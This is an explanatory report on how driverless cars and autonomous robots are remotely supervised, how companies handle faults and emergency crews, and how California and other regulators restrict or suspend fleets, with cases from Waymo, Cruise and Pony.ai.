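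Remote staff can work abroad, and the DMV told the Assembly committee that it accepts foreign driver's licenses. An early draft would have required remote staff to be in California, but the Alliance for Automotive Innovation objected that this had no apparent safety benefit and could deter companies based elsewhere. The objection is reasonable with regard to distance, since a worker in Arizona can see the same video as one in Los Angeles. Foreign licenses are a stronger reason for concern because they don't show knowledge of American traffic law, such as when to stop for a school bus. The state could require all remote assistants to pass a test on California's rules, wherever they live.

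According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company's own vetting includes checks of driving history and criminal records, drug tests, and assessments of color vision and spatial recognition. A specially trained team in the United States responds to collisions.

California sets no minimum number of assistants. A company only has to describe how it assigns requests and decides how many people to have available. According to Heavy Duty Trucking, the section on remote staff in an earlier draft would have required companies to assess a maximum number of vehicles and report it to the department.

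### Supervisors who cannot drive

The European Union's Machinery Regulation gives supervisors much narrower powers. Annex III requires a supervisory function for autonomous mobile machines only "where relevant". Supervisors can use it only to stop or start the machine remotely, or to move it to a safe position and state. These commands may work only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or by camera, and its protective devices are operating. The function must also alert the supervisor to present or impending danger.

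The visibility condition addresses a known cause of accidents. In the 2024 case described earlier, a coworker restarted a robot without knowing that someone was inside its enclosure. That robot was not mobile, but a supervisor restarting a cart from a distant control room could make the same mistake. The Regulation also requires the machine to perform its safety functions by itself even while a supervisor is giving commands, so a start command must not override the sensor that detects a person.

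The machine must not be able to operate when its supervisory function is inactive, so a network outage could stop every cart in a warehouse at once. The layout should therefore leave fire exits and main aisles usable wherever the carts stop.

The Annex doesn't specify how many machines one person may supervise. *Safety and Highly Automated Machinery* (de Koning, 2025) proposes basing the supervisor's role on how well a machine can recognize a hazard and respond to it, compared with how fast a person can react. The idea comes from research on off-road machines, such as those used in mining and forestry. It would give an employer a better basis for staffing than a fixed ratio, though de Koning acknowledges that its effectiveness is uncertain.

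The Machinery Regulation excludes most road vehicles, and Germany added its own rules for driverless cars to its Road Traffic Act in 2021. Each vehicle needs a technical supervisor, a person who can deactivate it and approve maneuvers from outside. When a car can't continue, it proposes a maneuver and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge it. If the supervisor approves, the car carries out the maneuver. If an instructed maneuver would endanger someone, the car must not carry it out and must enter a minimal risk condition. The school bus case is a reason to test whether cars meet this requirement.

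A German technical supervisor may look after several cars, with no fixed limit, and doesn't have to watch each one continuously. A 2022 ordinance requires supervisors to have a technical background, such as an engineering degree or technician certification. This is far stricter than California's requirement for remote assistants. An engineer may be better at interpreting a fault message, but deciding whether a car can pass a parked truck mostly takes driving experience. The requirement could also make it harder to find extra staff for a surge.

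### Staffing ratios and the dispute over disclosure

Waymo has published the clearest staffing figures. As of February 17, 2026, it had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. About half the assistants work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week, or about 340 miles for each hour an assistant was on duty.

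If Waymo's cars needed as much help as those in the earlier example, 3,000 of them would keep 25 assistants busy on average, so 70 would be plenty on a normal day. They might not be enough during a blackout. If all 829 cars in the affected part of San Francisco had each needed two minutes of help at once, 70 assistants would have taken 24 minutes to help them all, and none would have been free to help cars in other cities.

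Nobody outside the company can replace these assumptions with actual figures. All seven companies refused to tell Senator Edward J. Markey's office how often their remote staff intervene. One assistant for 43 cars could be more than enough if each car needs help once a day, but too few if each needs it every ten minutes. Markey's office has called for a federal investigation, and the senator is working on legislation.

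At the San Francisco hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars in operation, although the company had published its worldwide figures two weeks earlier. The worldwide ratio doesn't show how many people were available during the blackout or how many of the 3,000 cars were on the road. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that city supervisors were not convinced the company's promises were enough.

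The company also treats detailed data on stops as confidential. It voluntarily released the total of 1,593 but said this didn't waive its claims over other data, so the city can't see where the cars stopped or for how long. Waymo fairly points out that its records don't always show whether a stopped car needed an assistant. Companies may also worry that request rates would show competitors how mature their software is. That is a weak reason to withhold the time and place of a stop on a public street, since any passerby could have recorded them.

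A regulator could avoid much of this dispute by asking about waiting times instead of staff numbers. Each month, a company could report the share of requests it answered within 30 seconds, the longest wait, and both figures for its busiest hour. A company with excellent software and few assistants would do well on this measure, while one with many assistants and constant requests might not.

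## Procedures for failures and emergencies

A quick answer from a remote assistant helps only if the car has stopped somewhere it can safely wait. A company therefore has to plan the whole response in advance, from the first sign of a fault until someone takes the car away.

### From the fault to the tow truck

If a stone cracks the main forward sensor of a driverless taxi carrying a passenger at 35 mph, the car's software can detect a dead sensor in a fraction of a second by comparing the sensors with one another and checking that each one sends data on time. A car that leaves its operational design domain goes through the same sequence, even though nothing has broken.

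The software then selects a fallback, which is a way to end the trip safely. The best choice depends on what still works.

| What still works | Best fallback | Remaining danger |
|---|---|---|
| Steering, brakes and most sensors | Drive slowly to a parking space or side street | Faster traffic comes up behind |
| Steering and brakes, but little forward vision | Pull over along a path that the software computed before the fault | Someone has stepped into that path |
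| Brakes only | Stop in the lane with the hazard lights on | A driver behind notices too late |

California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company's description of these reactions to include moving the car a safe distance from active lanes "to the extent practicable". The qualification makes sense because a car that cannot steer may be unable to leave its lane safely.

Once the car has reached a minimal risk condition, it has to alert someone. California requires a communication link with a redundant network, and the company must monitor both the link and the car continuously. If the link fails completely, staff should treat this as an alarm and send a technician to the car's last known position. The company must also tell the DMV which employees handle which tasks after such a stop.

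Those employees talk to the passenger and immobilize the car so that it can't pull away while someone is standing in front of it. If they don't immobilize it, its sensor could recover and the software could resume the trip, and the car could hit a firefighter who thought it was off. This step is easy to overlook because a stopped car looks safe. A technician then drives the car away, or a truck tows it.

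#### When the fallback fails

A fallback needs power, brakes and a working computer, and the original fault may have disabled one of them. Companies must therefore also describe a failure mitigation strategy, which is a last resort for when the driving system can't complete its own fallback, according to the California State Assembly. In one common design, the brakes have a separate controller with its own power supply. The main computer sends that controller a message many times a second, and the controller applies the brakes if the messages stop.

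The brake controller has to act quickly when the driving system shuts down. Pony.ai's test car hit a sign within 2.5 seconds of such a shutdown, and a car at 35 mph covers 39 m in that time. But a simple brake controller can't detect the road, so it may stop the car on a curve or in the middle of an intersection. Engineers should test the controller by cutting power to the main computer at speed on a closed track, including on bends and wet surfaces.

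A fallback does not start if the software detects nothing wrong. At 4:10 a.m. on June 6, 2022, Engine 9 of the San Francisco Fire Department was on its way to a fire under a freeway. According to the crew's report, a driverless Cruise car went through a stop sign and kept moving into the intersection toward the engine. In such a case, only people outside the car can protect themselves, and they need a way to get out of its path or make it stop.

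### Places where stopping is dangerous

In early 2023 Cruise told Fortune (*Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers*, 2023) that its driverless cars sometimes "enter a fail state" and pause for long periods because of a cautious safety design. Stopping when in doubt helps prevent collisions with the car itself, but it shifts some of the risk to people the software doesn't account for, such as passengers on the bus behind the car or someone waiting for an ambulance.

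Rail tracks are the clearest exception to the rule that a self-driving car should stop when a fault occurs. American crossing signals generally give at least 20 seconds of warning before a train arrives, and a remote assistant who takes ten seconds to respond can use up half of that time. A freight train at 55 mph can take a mile to stop. The car should therefore stay off the crossing until there is room for it on the far side. If a fault occurs on the tracks, the car should keep moving until it is clear of them, even with a cracked sensor. If it can't move, staff should get the passengers out and call the railroad before they call a tow truck. A blue sign at the crossing gives the emergency number and the crossing's identification code, and a company can store both on its map.

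The danger of stopping in a live lane depends on the speed of the traffic. A driver at 25 mph who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard on a dry road needs about 26 m to stop. At 65 mph the same driver needs about 104 m, so even a driver who is not at fault may hit a car stopped just past a freeway bend. Stopping in the lane for a minute or two is often acceptable on a quiet city street, but on a freeway it will often be safer to drive slowly to the shoulder, even with degraded sensors.

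Making room for a fire engine matters more than stopping. Drivers normally pull over to the right and stop, but on a narrow street with parked cars on both sides there may be nowhere to pull over. In that case it helps to drive on to the next gap, because a car that halts when it detects flashing lights will block the street.

### Blocked emergency crews in San Francisco

Driverless taxis spread in San Francisco in 2022 and 2023. City agencies documented at least 92 incidents between late May and December 2022 in which the cars disrupted traffic, public transit or emergency crews (Ionescu, 2023, *San Francisco Officials Detail Self-Driving Car ‘Mayhem’ in Letter to State*). On the night of September 23, five Cruise cars blocked lanes on Mission Street. In another case, firefighters smashed the window of a Cruise car that had driven into an active fire scene.

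By August 2023, the number of unexpected stops reported since driverless service began had grown to almost 600, according to the City & County of San Francisco's slides *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023). The fire department had also logged about 50 written reports of interference that year, or roughly seven a month.

The city thought the 600 reported stops were probably a fraction of the real number. Most reports came from late at night, when few people are around to see a stalled car, and many witnesses wouldn't think to call 911 about one. Cruise and Waymo didn't disclose their own counts. The California State Assembly reports that the DMV learned about stalled cars only from social media and the news. The reported stops lasted from minutes to hours and were concentrated downtown, at intersections and on streets with transit or bicycle routes.

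Robotaxi interference was rare compared with the number of emergencies. San Francisco's busiest engine answers about 9,100 calls a year, so it alone would have had about 5,500 by early August, while the whole department had reported 50 cases of interference. Even if crews reported only one case in ten, the cars affected a small share of calls. But a fire crew can't tell in advance on which calls a delay of a few minutes will matter, and it can't control whether a robotaxi is in the way.

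The individual reports are more useful than the totals because they show what went wrong. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, describes two incidents at the same fire station in June 2023. On June 5, a Waymo car blocked Engine 2 from leaving on an urgent call, and a Waymo employee took more than two minutes to get the car to move. On June 7, another driverless car blocked the same engine. The crew reached a Waymo employee remotely, but it took more than eight minutes to put the car into manual mode and move it. That is more than twice the National Fire Protection Association's four-minute target for the first engine's drive to a fire.

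In another incident, Mission Local reports that a police officer shouted "No! You stay!" at a Waymo car that nearly rolled over a hose in use at a fire. Emergency crews need to be able both to hold a car in place and to move it, because a button that only stops the car would have helped with the hose but not at the fire station.

The city acted without waiting for the state. SFCTA (2023) told its board in October 2023 that the emergency management department had begun sending companies the location of each active fire and how far to stay from it. It was too early to know whether this worked. In the same presentation, the agency warned about power cuts that darken traffic signals, more than two years before the blackout of December 2025.

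### California's duties since July 2026

The complaints from San Francisco led to a 2024 state law, Assembly Bill 1777, which the DMV built into its new rules. Since July 1, 2026, companies with driverless cars in commercial service have had to certify that they meet the requirements below.

| Duty | What the company must provide | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency phone line | Remote staff who know the car's situation and answer within 30 seconds, whenever a car is on a public road | How soon they must solve the problem |
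| Voice contact at the car | A two-way device that connects emergency crews to remote staff within 30 seconds | How well it works beside a siren |
| Remote control | Staff who can immobilize the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs | How soon the car must move |
| Exclusion zone | An instruction to the fleet, within two minutes of an official's message, to leave or avoid an area for as long as the official specifies | How soon the last car must be out |
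| Override | If the car has an override system, police and firefighters must be able to use it, and the company must train them | Whether the car has one |

The June 7 case shows why the third row matters most. The crew had already reached a Waymo employee, so a promise to answer within 30 seconds might not have cut much from the eight minutes. The state could add a deadline for the car to start moving, perhaps two minutes from the first request, with an exception for mechanical breakdowns.

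An exclusion zone can be clear before fire engines arrive if an official sends the message as they leave the station. Suppose the zone has a radius of a quarter of a mile and the company uses its full two minutes. A car at the center then needs another minute to drive out at 15 mph. If the official waits until the crew is on the scene, cars may be in the way for the first three minutes, or longer if traffic is bad.

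After some commenters objected that an earlier draft went beyond the 2024 law, the California DMV rewrote its definition of the zone to match the statute. The rule therefore sets a deadline for the company's instruction. The DMV went further in its public announcement, stating that any car already inside the zone must leave, no others may enter, and violations can lead to restrictions or suspension.

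A city also has to sign up before it can use the zones. Once an official gives notice, the company has 30 business days, or about six weeks, to supply what the official needs to send messages. A city that waits until a wildfire to give notice may therefore not be able to use the zones in time.

The adopted text limits the certification to vehicles rated under 10,001 pounds, although the DMV's announcement presents the 30-second deadline for answering and the exclusion zones as part of rules for all classes. Truck companies would be wise to meet the same deadlines, because a stalled truck blocks more of the road than a smaller vehicle and is harder to tow.

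Exclusion zones and phone calls don't work for every police operation. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a Waymo car met a highway patrol traffic break, in which patrol cars weave across all the lanes to hold vehicles back. The Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder before the officers blocked it. An exclusion zone suits a burning building, but a traffic break moves along the road, and an officer weaving across a freeway can't make a phone call, so the car itself has to respond correctly to the patrol car.

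Engine 2's problem was at the station, so exclusion zones around fires wouldn't have helped it either. A company could map the street in front of every fire station and hospital ambulance bay as a place where its cars never wait or pick up passengers.

To find out how well the duties work in practice, a city can keep three figures for each incident:

- the seconds until someone answers
- the minutes from that answer until the car moves
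- the minutes from an exclusion message until the last car has left.

It can also collect them in a drill, without waiting for a fire. The DMV's own data will help only in part, because the reports on immobilized cars leave out a car that blocks an ambulance and then drives on by itself. For each immobilized car, a company must report how many minutes it stood still and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, interfered with an emergency scene, stopped on rail tracks or stalled together with others.

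#### What the first-responder plan contains

California has required a plan for emergency crews since 2018. The 2026 rules demand more detail and an annual update. According to the California State Assembly, the plan must explain:

- where and in what conditions the car operates
- what remote staff can do, and how to reach them by phone or through the car
- how to recognize the car, approach it safely and tell whether it is in autonomous mode
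- how to immobilize it with an override system, if it has one
- where to find the registration, permit and proof of insurance
- where its electrical power comes from and how to disconnect it
- how to drive or remove it, with or without help from remote staff.

A document with all of this is useful for training, but firefighters won't have time to read it at a fire. Companies should also supply a one-page card that starts with the phone number and how to keep the car from moving. If several companies operate in a city, their cards should share one layout, so that firefighters don't have to remember the steps for each brand.

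### The recall over directions from police

On November 19, 2026, Waymo filed a recall over how its cars behave at intersections where a person directs traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision. A Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked the officer from view. Rivers writes that the cars "failed to stay stopped for police hand signals". The car therefore most likely stopped correctly, lost sight of the officer and moved off as if the instruction had ended.

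A human driver who loses sight of a traffic officer behind a passing truck assumes the officer is still there. A self-driving car's software has to store that assumption explicitly. It could, for example, keep the last instruction in force until the officer gives a new one, or until the car can see the whole intersection and nobody is directing traffic. A remote assistant may not help much, because the assistant relies on the car's cameras and the truck blocks those too.

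If a car keeps following an officer's instruction to wait after the officer has left, it becomes another obstruction at an already disrupted intersection. After a set time, the car could ask a remote assistant whether the officer has gone and, if so, creep forward, ready to stop.

Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* raises two harder cases. The person waving the car through a red light may not be an officer, or an officer's detour may lead to a freeway the car isn't allowed to use. In the first case, the car can usually wait while an assistant checks. In the second, the company should agree with the police in advance on what the car will do, because an officer who has just closed a street won't want to discuss the car's permit at the scene.

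Waymo's cars had made a similar mistake with school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus sometimes set off again before the bus had turned off its red lights or pulled in its stop sign. In both recalls, the car began the right response but ended it too soon. Testers should therefore check how a car ends a stop as carefully as how it begins one, for example by driving a truck between the car and the officer.

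Waymo finished the software update for hand-directed traffic on November 6, about two weeks before it filed the recall, which covers 4,488 cars. Finishing the update does not establish that it works. Federal investigators are examining whether Waymo's earlier school bus update worked, because most of the violations under review happened after the company had installed it.

### A procedure for warehouses and sidewalks

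An operator of warehouse carts or delivery robots can fit its emergency procedure on one page. The times in the table are suggestions that each site should adjust.

| Step | Warehouse cart | Sidewalk robot |
|---|---|---|
| Stop it | Anyone may press the stop button, and no one gets in trouble for a false alarm | Remote staff stop it at the request of any bystander, police officer or firefighter |
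| Reach someone | The shift supervisor's name and radio channel are on every cart | A phone number and robot ID are on every side in large print and in braille, with a call button low enough for a wheelchair user |
| Make it safe | Close that stretch of the route to other carts, and lock off the power before anyone reaches in | Hold the wheels still while someone is touching it, then release them if a person has to push it |
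| Clear the way | Move it from a fire exit at once | Move it from a road or curb ramp within 5 minutes, and from the rest of the sidewalk within 30 |
| Keep the evidence | Save logs and camera footage before switching it off and on again, and photograph the scene | Do the same, and save the remote operator's commands and any calls from the public |
| Restart it | The supervisor checks in person that everyone is clear | A trained employee checks the robot's surroundings by camera or in person |

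The table lists saving evidence before restarting because a restart can erase the data that would explain the fault. California requires driverless cars to record sensor data for at least 30 seconds before a collision, in a form that nobody can alter, and the data must be kept for three years. This rule is a sensible model for smaller robots, but operators should also save data when there was no collision, because the footage may be the only record of why a robot stopped on a ramp, for example.

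Who authorizes a restart should depend on what happened. After a routine stop for a box in the aisle, the cart can resume by itself once the path is clear. After a fault, the supervisor or trained employee decides. If the robot hurt someone, or nobody can explain why it stopped, a safety manager who isn't responsible for that day's deliveries should decide, because a supervisor with a truck waiting at the dock has a strong incentive to believe the problem is gone.

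The operator should rehearse the procedure when it is hardest to carry out, such as during a night shift with few staff. One employee can stop a robot without warning on a curb ramp or in front of a fire exit, while another plays a bystander who knows nothing about robots and uses only the information on the robot's label. The drill ends when the ramp or exit is clear and someone has saved the logs.

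## Deciding when to limit or suspend

An operator can handle each failure well and still have too many failures. Someone has to notice when a series of stalls, crashes or traffic violations calls for limits on the whole fleet, and that depends first on what companies and police are required to report.

### What the authorities can see

California now collects five main kinds of record about failures and violations by driverless cars.

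| Record | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Federal crash reports | Crashes in testing and commercial service, whoever caused them | The miles driven, so there is no crash rate |
| Immobilization reports | Cars that a person had to drive or retrieve from a traffic lane | Long stops that end when the car drives on |
| Hard-braking reports | Sudden braking by test cars on roads with limits of 35 mph or more | Cars in commercial service |
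| System-failure reports | Malfunctions that made a person in the driver's seat take over | Malfunctions in a driverless taxi, where nobody can take over |
| Police notices | Traffic violations that an officer observes | Violations that no officer sees |

Companies send crash reports to NHTSA under a 2021 federal order. The California DMV deployment rules require a copy for every crash in the state, and would still do so if the federal government withdrew its order.

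The number of crashes is a poor basis for restricting a company. Of the 218 crashes with injuries that companies have reported since 2021, 183 caused minor injuries and seven caused serious ones, according to the California State Assembly. Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported collisions, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. A growing fleet can also have more crashes even as each car's driving improves.

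A regulator needs mileage to calculate a rate. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, compared driverless cars with human drivers in 2026. It could calculate rates only for Waymo because no other company's mileage was available, according to Carrier Management (2026). California now requires companies to report the miles each vehicle drives, which should provide the missing mileage for that state.

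According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California*, hard-braking reports cover only testing. Braking data from commercial service would help show whether the cars' own braking contributes to rear-end collisions. In 2023 NHTSA investigated Cruise after complaints that its cars braked too hard and other drivers ran into them, and it closed the case in 2024 after a software recall. Rear-end collisions are also Waymo's weakest category. The company calculates that it has 48% fewer injury crashes of this kind than human drivers would, compared with 96% fewer at intersections.

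The reports can also arrive late. Test fleets report immobilizations monthly, but commercial fleets report them only at the end of each quarter, so the DMV might not receive data on a run of stalls in early July until September 30. If it receives a credible complaint or sees a video on social media before then, it can ask the company for footage, the software version and a list of all similar incidents. A company that fails to answer can lose its permit.

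#### Police notices

Since July 1, 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law has been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the company. The company must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marks it urgent because the car seemed to be driving dangerously. The regulation and California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) both give July 1 as the start date, though the Assembly's overview gives January 1.

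The notice carries no fine, even when a car has run a red light. Critics quoted by Land Line, a trucking magazine, pointed out that the 2024 law behind the notices doesn't specify what happens to a company that receives one. Waymo does get fined for parking violations. It received more than 8,300 parking tickets in San Francisco between January 2025 and July 2026, with fines of nearly $1 million, according to Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). That is about $120 per ticket.

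Fines alone might not change much. Waymo's parking tickets rose from 589 in 2024 to 4,178 in 2025, although its business in the city was also growing. A notice can do more if the DMV acts on it, because the department can demand sensor data and video of the violation. Ten notices for the same illegal turn would be good evidence of a software fault.

The critics also complained that the law set no consequence for failing to forward a notice. The DMV has since warned that such a failure can lead to restriction, suspension or revocation. The requirement may be hard to enforce, because the officer leaves the notice in the car or hands it to an employee after a traffic stop, and doesn't have to send the DMV a copy. A police department could solve this by emailing the DMV a photo of every notice.

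#### Robots with no comparable reports

Most sidewalk robots fall outside this system, and a city learns only what its permits require companies to report. Workplace reporting is also limited. American employers must report a work-related death to OSHA within eight hours, and an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission within 24 hours. They don't have to report near misses or how many hours their robots ran, so OSHA can't calculate a type of robot's injury rate per hour of use.

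A city could fill much of this gap with a monthly spreadsheet listing the miles each robot traveled, every injury, and the time, place and duration of every stop that blocked a ramp or road.

### From a correction to revocation

The 2026 rules give the DMV several options short of suspension. The table lists the main responses from mildest to most severe, with the legal test for a commercial permit.

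| Response | Problem it suits | Legal test |
|---|---|---|
| Correction, such as a software update | The company understands the fault and can fix it before it is likely to recur | None for a voluntary fix; a federal recall requires a safety defect or a breach of a safety standard |
| Smaller fleet | Stalled cars block streets or overwhelm remote staff | The problem doesn't require full suspension or revocation |
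| Narrower domain or shorter hours | The fault occurs only in certain places, weather or hours | Same as for a smaller fleet |
| Return of a safety driver | The fault could occur anywhere, but a person could catch it | Same as for a smaller fleet |
| Suspension | Nobody can explain or isolate a dangerous fault | A listed ground, such as a broken rule, misleading information or an "unreasonable risk" of injury |
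| Revocation | The company can't or won't operate safely | Same as for suspension |

The law leaves the choice of restriction almost entirely to the DMV and has no separate test for revocation. The department therefore has to fit the response to the fault. Reducing the fleet is often a poor fit because, although halving the number of cars roughly halves the number of incidents, each remaining car is as likely as before to misread a crosswalk.

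Reducing the size of a fleet works better when the cars get in each other's way. Halving a fleet of 100 cars reduces the number of possible pairs from 4,950 to 1,225, which removes about three-quarters of the chances for two cars to block each other.

A regulator also shouldn't have to try the mildest response first. If a company's cars may fail to brake for pedestrians, shrinking the fleet would endanger fewer people but still leave some at risk while the company looks for the cause.

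### Who can act before a hearing

The DMV normally has to give a company 30 days' written notice before restricting, suspending or revoking a commercial permit. If the company asks for a hearing within ten days, the order can't take effect until the DMV has held the hearing and made a decision.

The California DMV can act immediately on certain grounds, including an open federal recall, misrepresenting safety information and using automated functions that the company didn't disclose. The broadest ground is an imminent hazard, which the DMV's testing rules define as a condition with "a substantial likelihood" of severe injury before an investigation could be completed.

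The length of the investigation therefore matters. If a fault causes a severe injury once every 60 days on average, the chance of at least one during a 30-day investigation is 39% (1 − e^(−30/60)). If it causes one every ten years, the chance is 0.8%. The rules don't set a percentage, but only the first case looks like an imminent hazard.

After an immediate order, the company has five days to request a hearing, and the DMV must hold it within 21 days of the request. The order stays in force until then, so a company could be off the road for 26 days before anyone hears its case. The hearing officer would be the DMV's director or an employee the director appoints. Acting before a hearing is justified when lives are at risk, but an outside hearing officer would make the review more credible.

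For test fleets, the California DMV rules shorten the usual notice before suspension or revocation to 15 days. If the department finds an imminent hazard, it must act immediately against a test fleet but can choose whether to do so against a commercial one. Some discretion is reasonable for commercial fleets, even though they usually expose more people to risk, because suspending one may leave passengers with a less safe way to travel.

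Few other authorities can move as fast. NHTSA has to let a manufacturer respond before ordering a recall, though most companies recall their vehicles voluntarily. OSHA needs a court order. A city may need a council vote to impose a moratorium on delivery robots, so its permits should let staff remove a dangerous robot the same day and give the company a prompt hearing afterward.

### Pony.ai, 2021 and 2022

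In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a center divider and a traffic sign. Nobody was hurt, but the DMV suspended the company's driverless testing permit within weeks. (The Assembly's overview quotes a report that calls this a revocation.) The department was responding to a single crash rather than a trend, and at first it had no explanation for the crash.

Suspending Pony.ai's tests was justified because the driving system had shut down 2.5 seconds before the impact, and until someone found the cause, the same thing could have happened to any car with that software. Stopping the tests also caused the public little inconvenience. The later recall covered only three cars, and nobody depended on them to get to work. NHTSA accepted Pony.ai's correction and saw no need to take the cars off the road permanently.

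Under the current rules, the DMV could require a safety driver instead. An attentive driver who reacts in one second would have had a second and a half left to brake or steer, but one who was looking away might have reacted too late.

The DMV also withdrew Pony.ai's permit to test with safety drivers in 2022, after finding that the company had failed to monitor the driving records of those drivers. It restored the permit at the end of the year. The withdrawal was reasonable even though there had been no second crash, because a safety driver helps only if the company checks that the person is fit to drive.

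### Cruise, 2023

In August 2023, California's utilities commission allowed Cruise to expand to round-the-clock commercial service. Within days, Cruise cars had blocked emergency crews, stalled at intersections and collided with a fire truck. The DMV then negotiated the 50% fleet cut described earlier.

On October 2, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw the pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit the pedestrian and stopped, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. Engineers hired to review the crash found that the software had misclassified it as a side impact and tried to pull the car over. Pulling over was meant to bring the car to a safer place, but it injured the pedestrian further.

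Halving the number of cars on the road was a sensible response to blocked streets. But it could only lower the odds of a crash like this one, because every remaining car had the same software and therefore the same fault.

The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial service on October 24, citing an unreasonable risk to the public and misrepresentation of safety information. The department said the video Cruise first showed DMV staff ended before the car dragged the pedestrian. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. A law firm Cruise hired later reported that employees had tried to play all of it, that connection problems may have interfered, and that nobody had pointed out the dragging.

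That leaves some doubt about what happened at the meeting, but less doubt that Cruise withheld information from regulators. In a 2024 settlement with federal prosecutors, the company admitted submitting a false report to NHTSA that left out the dragging.

The fault itself had a fairly narrow remedy. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how the software responds after a crash. If Cruise had explained the dragging on the first day, the DMV might have been able to keep the cars parked only until that update was ready. Instead, the DMV had to consider what else Cruise hadn't disclosed. Cruise never regained permission to operate without a driver, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in late 2024.

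### The argument that suspensions cause injuries

Suspending driverless cars will lead to more injuries if they injure fewer people per mile than the human drivers who replace them. The best evidence for this argument is Waymo's data, which cover 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 and compare crashes per million miles with an estimate for human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
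|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The difference in the first row, 3.10 crashes per million miles, amounts to 841 fewer injury crashes over the whole distance. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. It takes its own crashes from the federal reports and human drivers' crashes from police records, and adjusts the human rate to account for where its cars drive most in each city.

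Waymo also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because an estimated 32% of them are never reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo would still have 74% fewer injury crashes. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious injuries.

Outside researchers have found a similar overall advantage. The IIHS study of about 50 million driverless miles in four cities found 81% fewer injury crashes than with human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). Crashes that a person would typically report to police fell by 68%. IIHS president David Harkey said the cars were safer "on a limited scale" in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026).

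The results for single cities are less settled. Carrier Management reports that IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo calculates that it has 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures cover different kinds of crash over different periods, so both could be right. City officials shouldn't assume that the national average applies to their city.

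Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) argues that being safer than human drivers is an unacceptably low standard. This is a good objection to using the average driver as the test for a permit. It is a weaker objection to considering human drivers' safety when deciding whether to suspend a service, because many passengers would go back to cars driven by people.

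A stronger reason for caution is that Waymo's record doesn't show whether another company's cars are safe or whether a recent software update introduced a fault. Another is that the human-driver benchmark excludes freeways, so it can't be used to estimate how much safety, if any, the public lost when the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways in November 2026 (Paoletto).

If a driverless fleet were suspended, human drivers wouldn't replace every mile. Suppose a fleet with Waymo's crash rates drives 1 million miles a week and has 0.67 injury crashes. If people drove all those miles instead, a week's suspension would add about 3.1 injury crashes. But Waymo's cars in California had passengers for only about 53% of their miles. If every passenger drove directly in a private car, people would drive about 530,000 miles and have 2.0 injury crashes, so the suspension would add 1.3. The increase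 would be smaller if some passengers took a bus or stayed home.

If an immediate suspension of this fleet had been mistaken and had lasted 26 days until a hearing, it would have led to between 5 and 12 extra injury crashes, which is a real harm even at the lower figure.

### Restrictions aimed at one hazard

The argument is much weaker against a restriction that covers only the dangerous part of the service. Suppose the same fleet develops a fault that occurs only in construction zones and causes an average of one extra injury crash a week. The company can avoid the zones by keeping its cars off certain roads, which removes 10% of their miles. The table assumes that human drivers replace every lost mile.

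| Response | Extra crashes from the fault | Extra crashes from human driving | Total per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Close the roads with construction zones | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Suspend the fleet | 0 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

In this example, the restriction prevents more than three times as many injury crashes as it causes, while the suspension causes more than it prevents. The restriction would be the best choice even if it missed a fifth of the construction zones, since the total would rise only to 0.5.

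The result changes when a fault is severe and nobody can confine it. Suspending this fleet would add about one crash involving serious injury or death every five weeks. If the fault could occur on any street and would probably cause one such crash every two weeks, suspension would be the safer choice.

The table also doesn't show who gets hurt. A road worker hit by a car in a construction zone gains nothing from the injuries the fleet prevents elsewhere. A good average shouldn't allow a company to leave a known danger to road crews in place, especially when it could easily avoid that danger.

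A restriction can have side effects. Cars barred from freeways will use city streets, where they drive more slowly but meet more pedestrians. The regulator should ask the company to estimate the extra miles on each type of road before imposing such a restriction, unless the hazard is too urgent to wait.

### Setting triggers in advance

California's rules don't say how many stalls or violations should lead to a restriction, so the DMV decides case by case. This gives it flexibility but exposes it to pressure. After a shocking video, officials may want to stop a whole fleet, while a company with a million riders can make any limit look unreasonable. Agreeing beforehand on how many stalls or violations lead to a restriction makes both kinds of pressure easier to resist.

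A trigger needs a measure, a normal rate, a period and a response. Suppose a fleet drives 1 million miles a month and normally has four immobilizations. If they happen independently, the monthly count will follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of four, so the regulator can calculate how often each trigger would raise a false alarm or catch a real problem.

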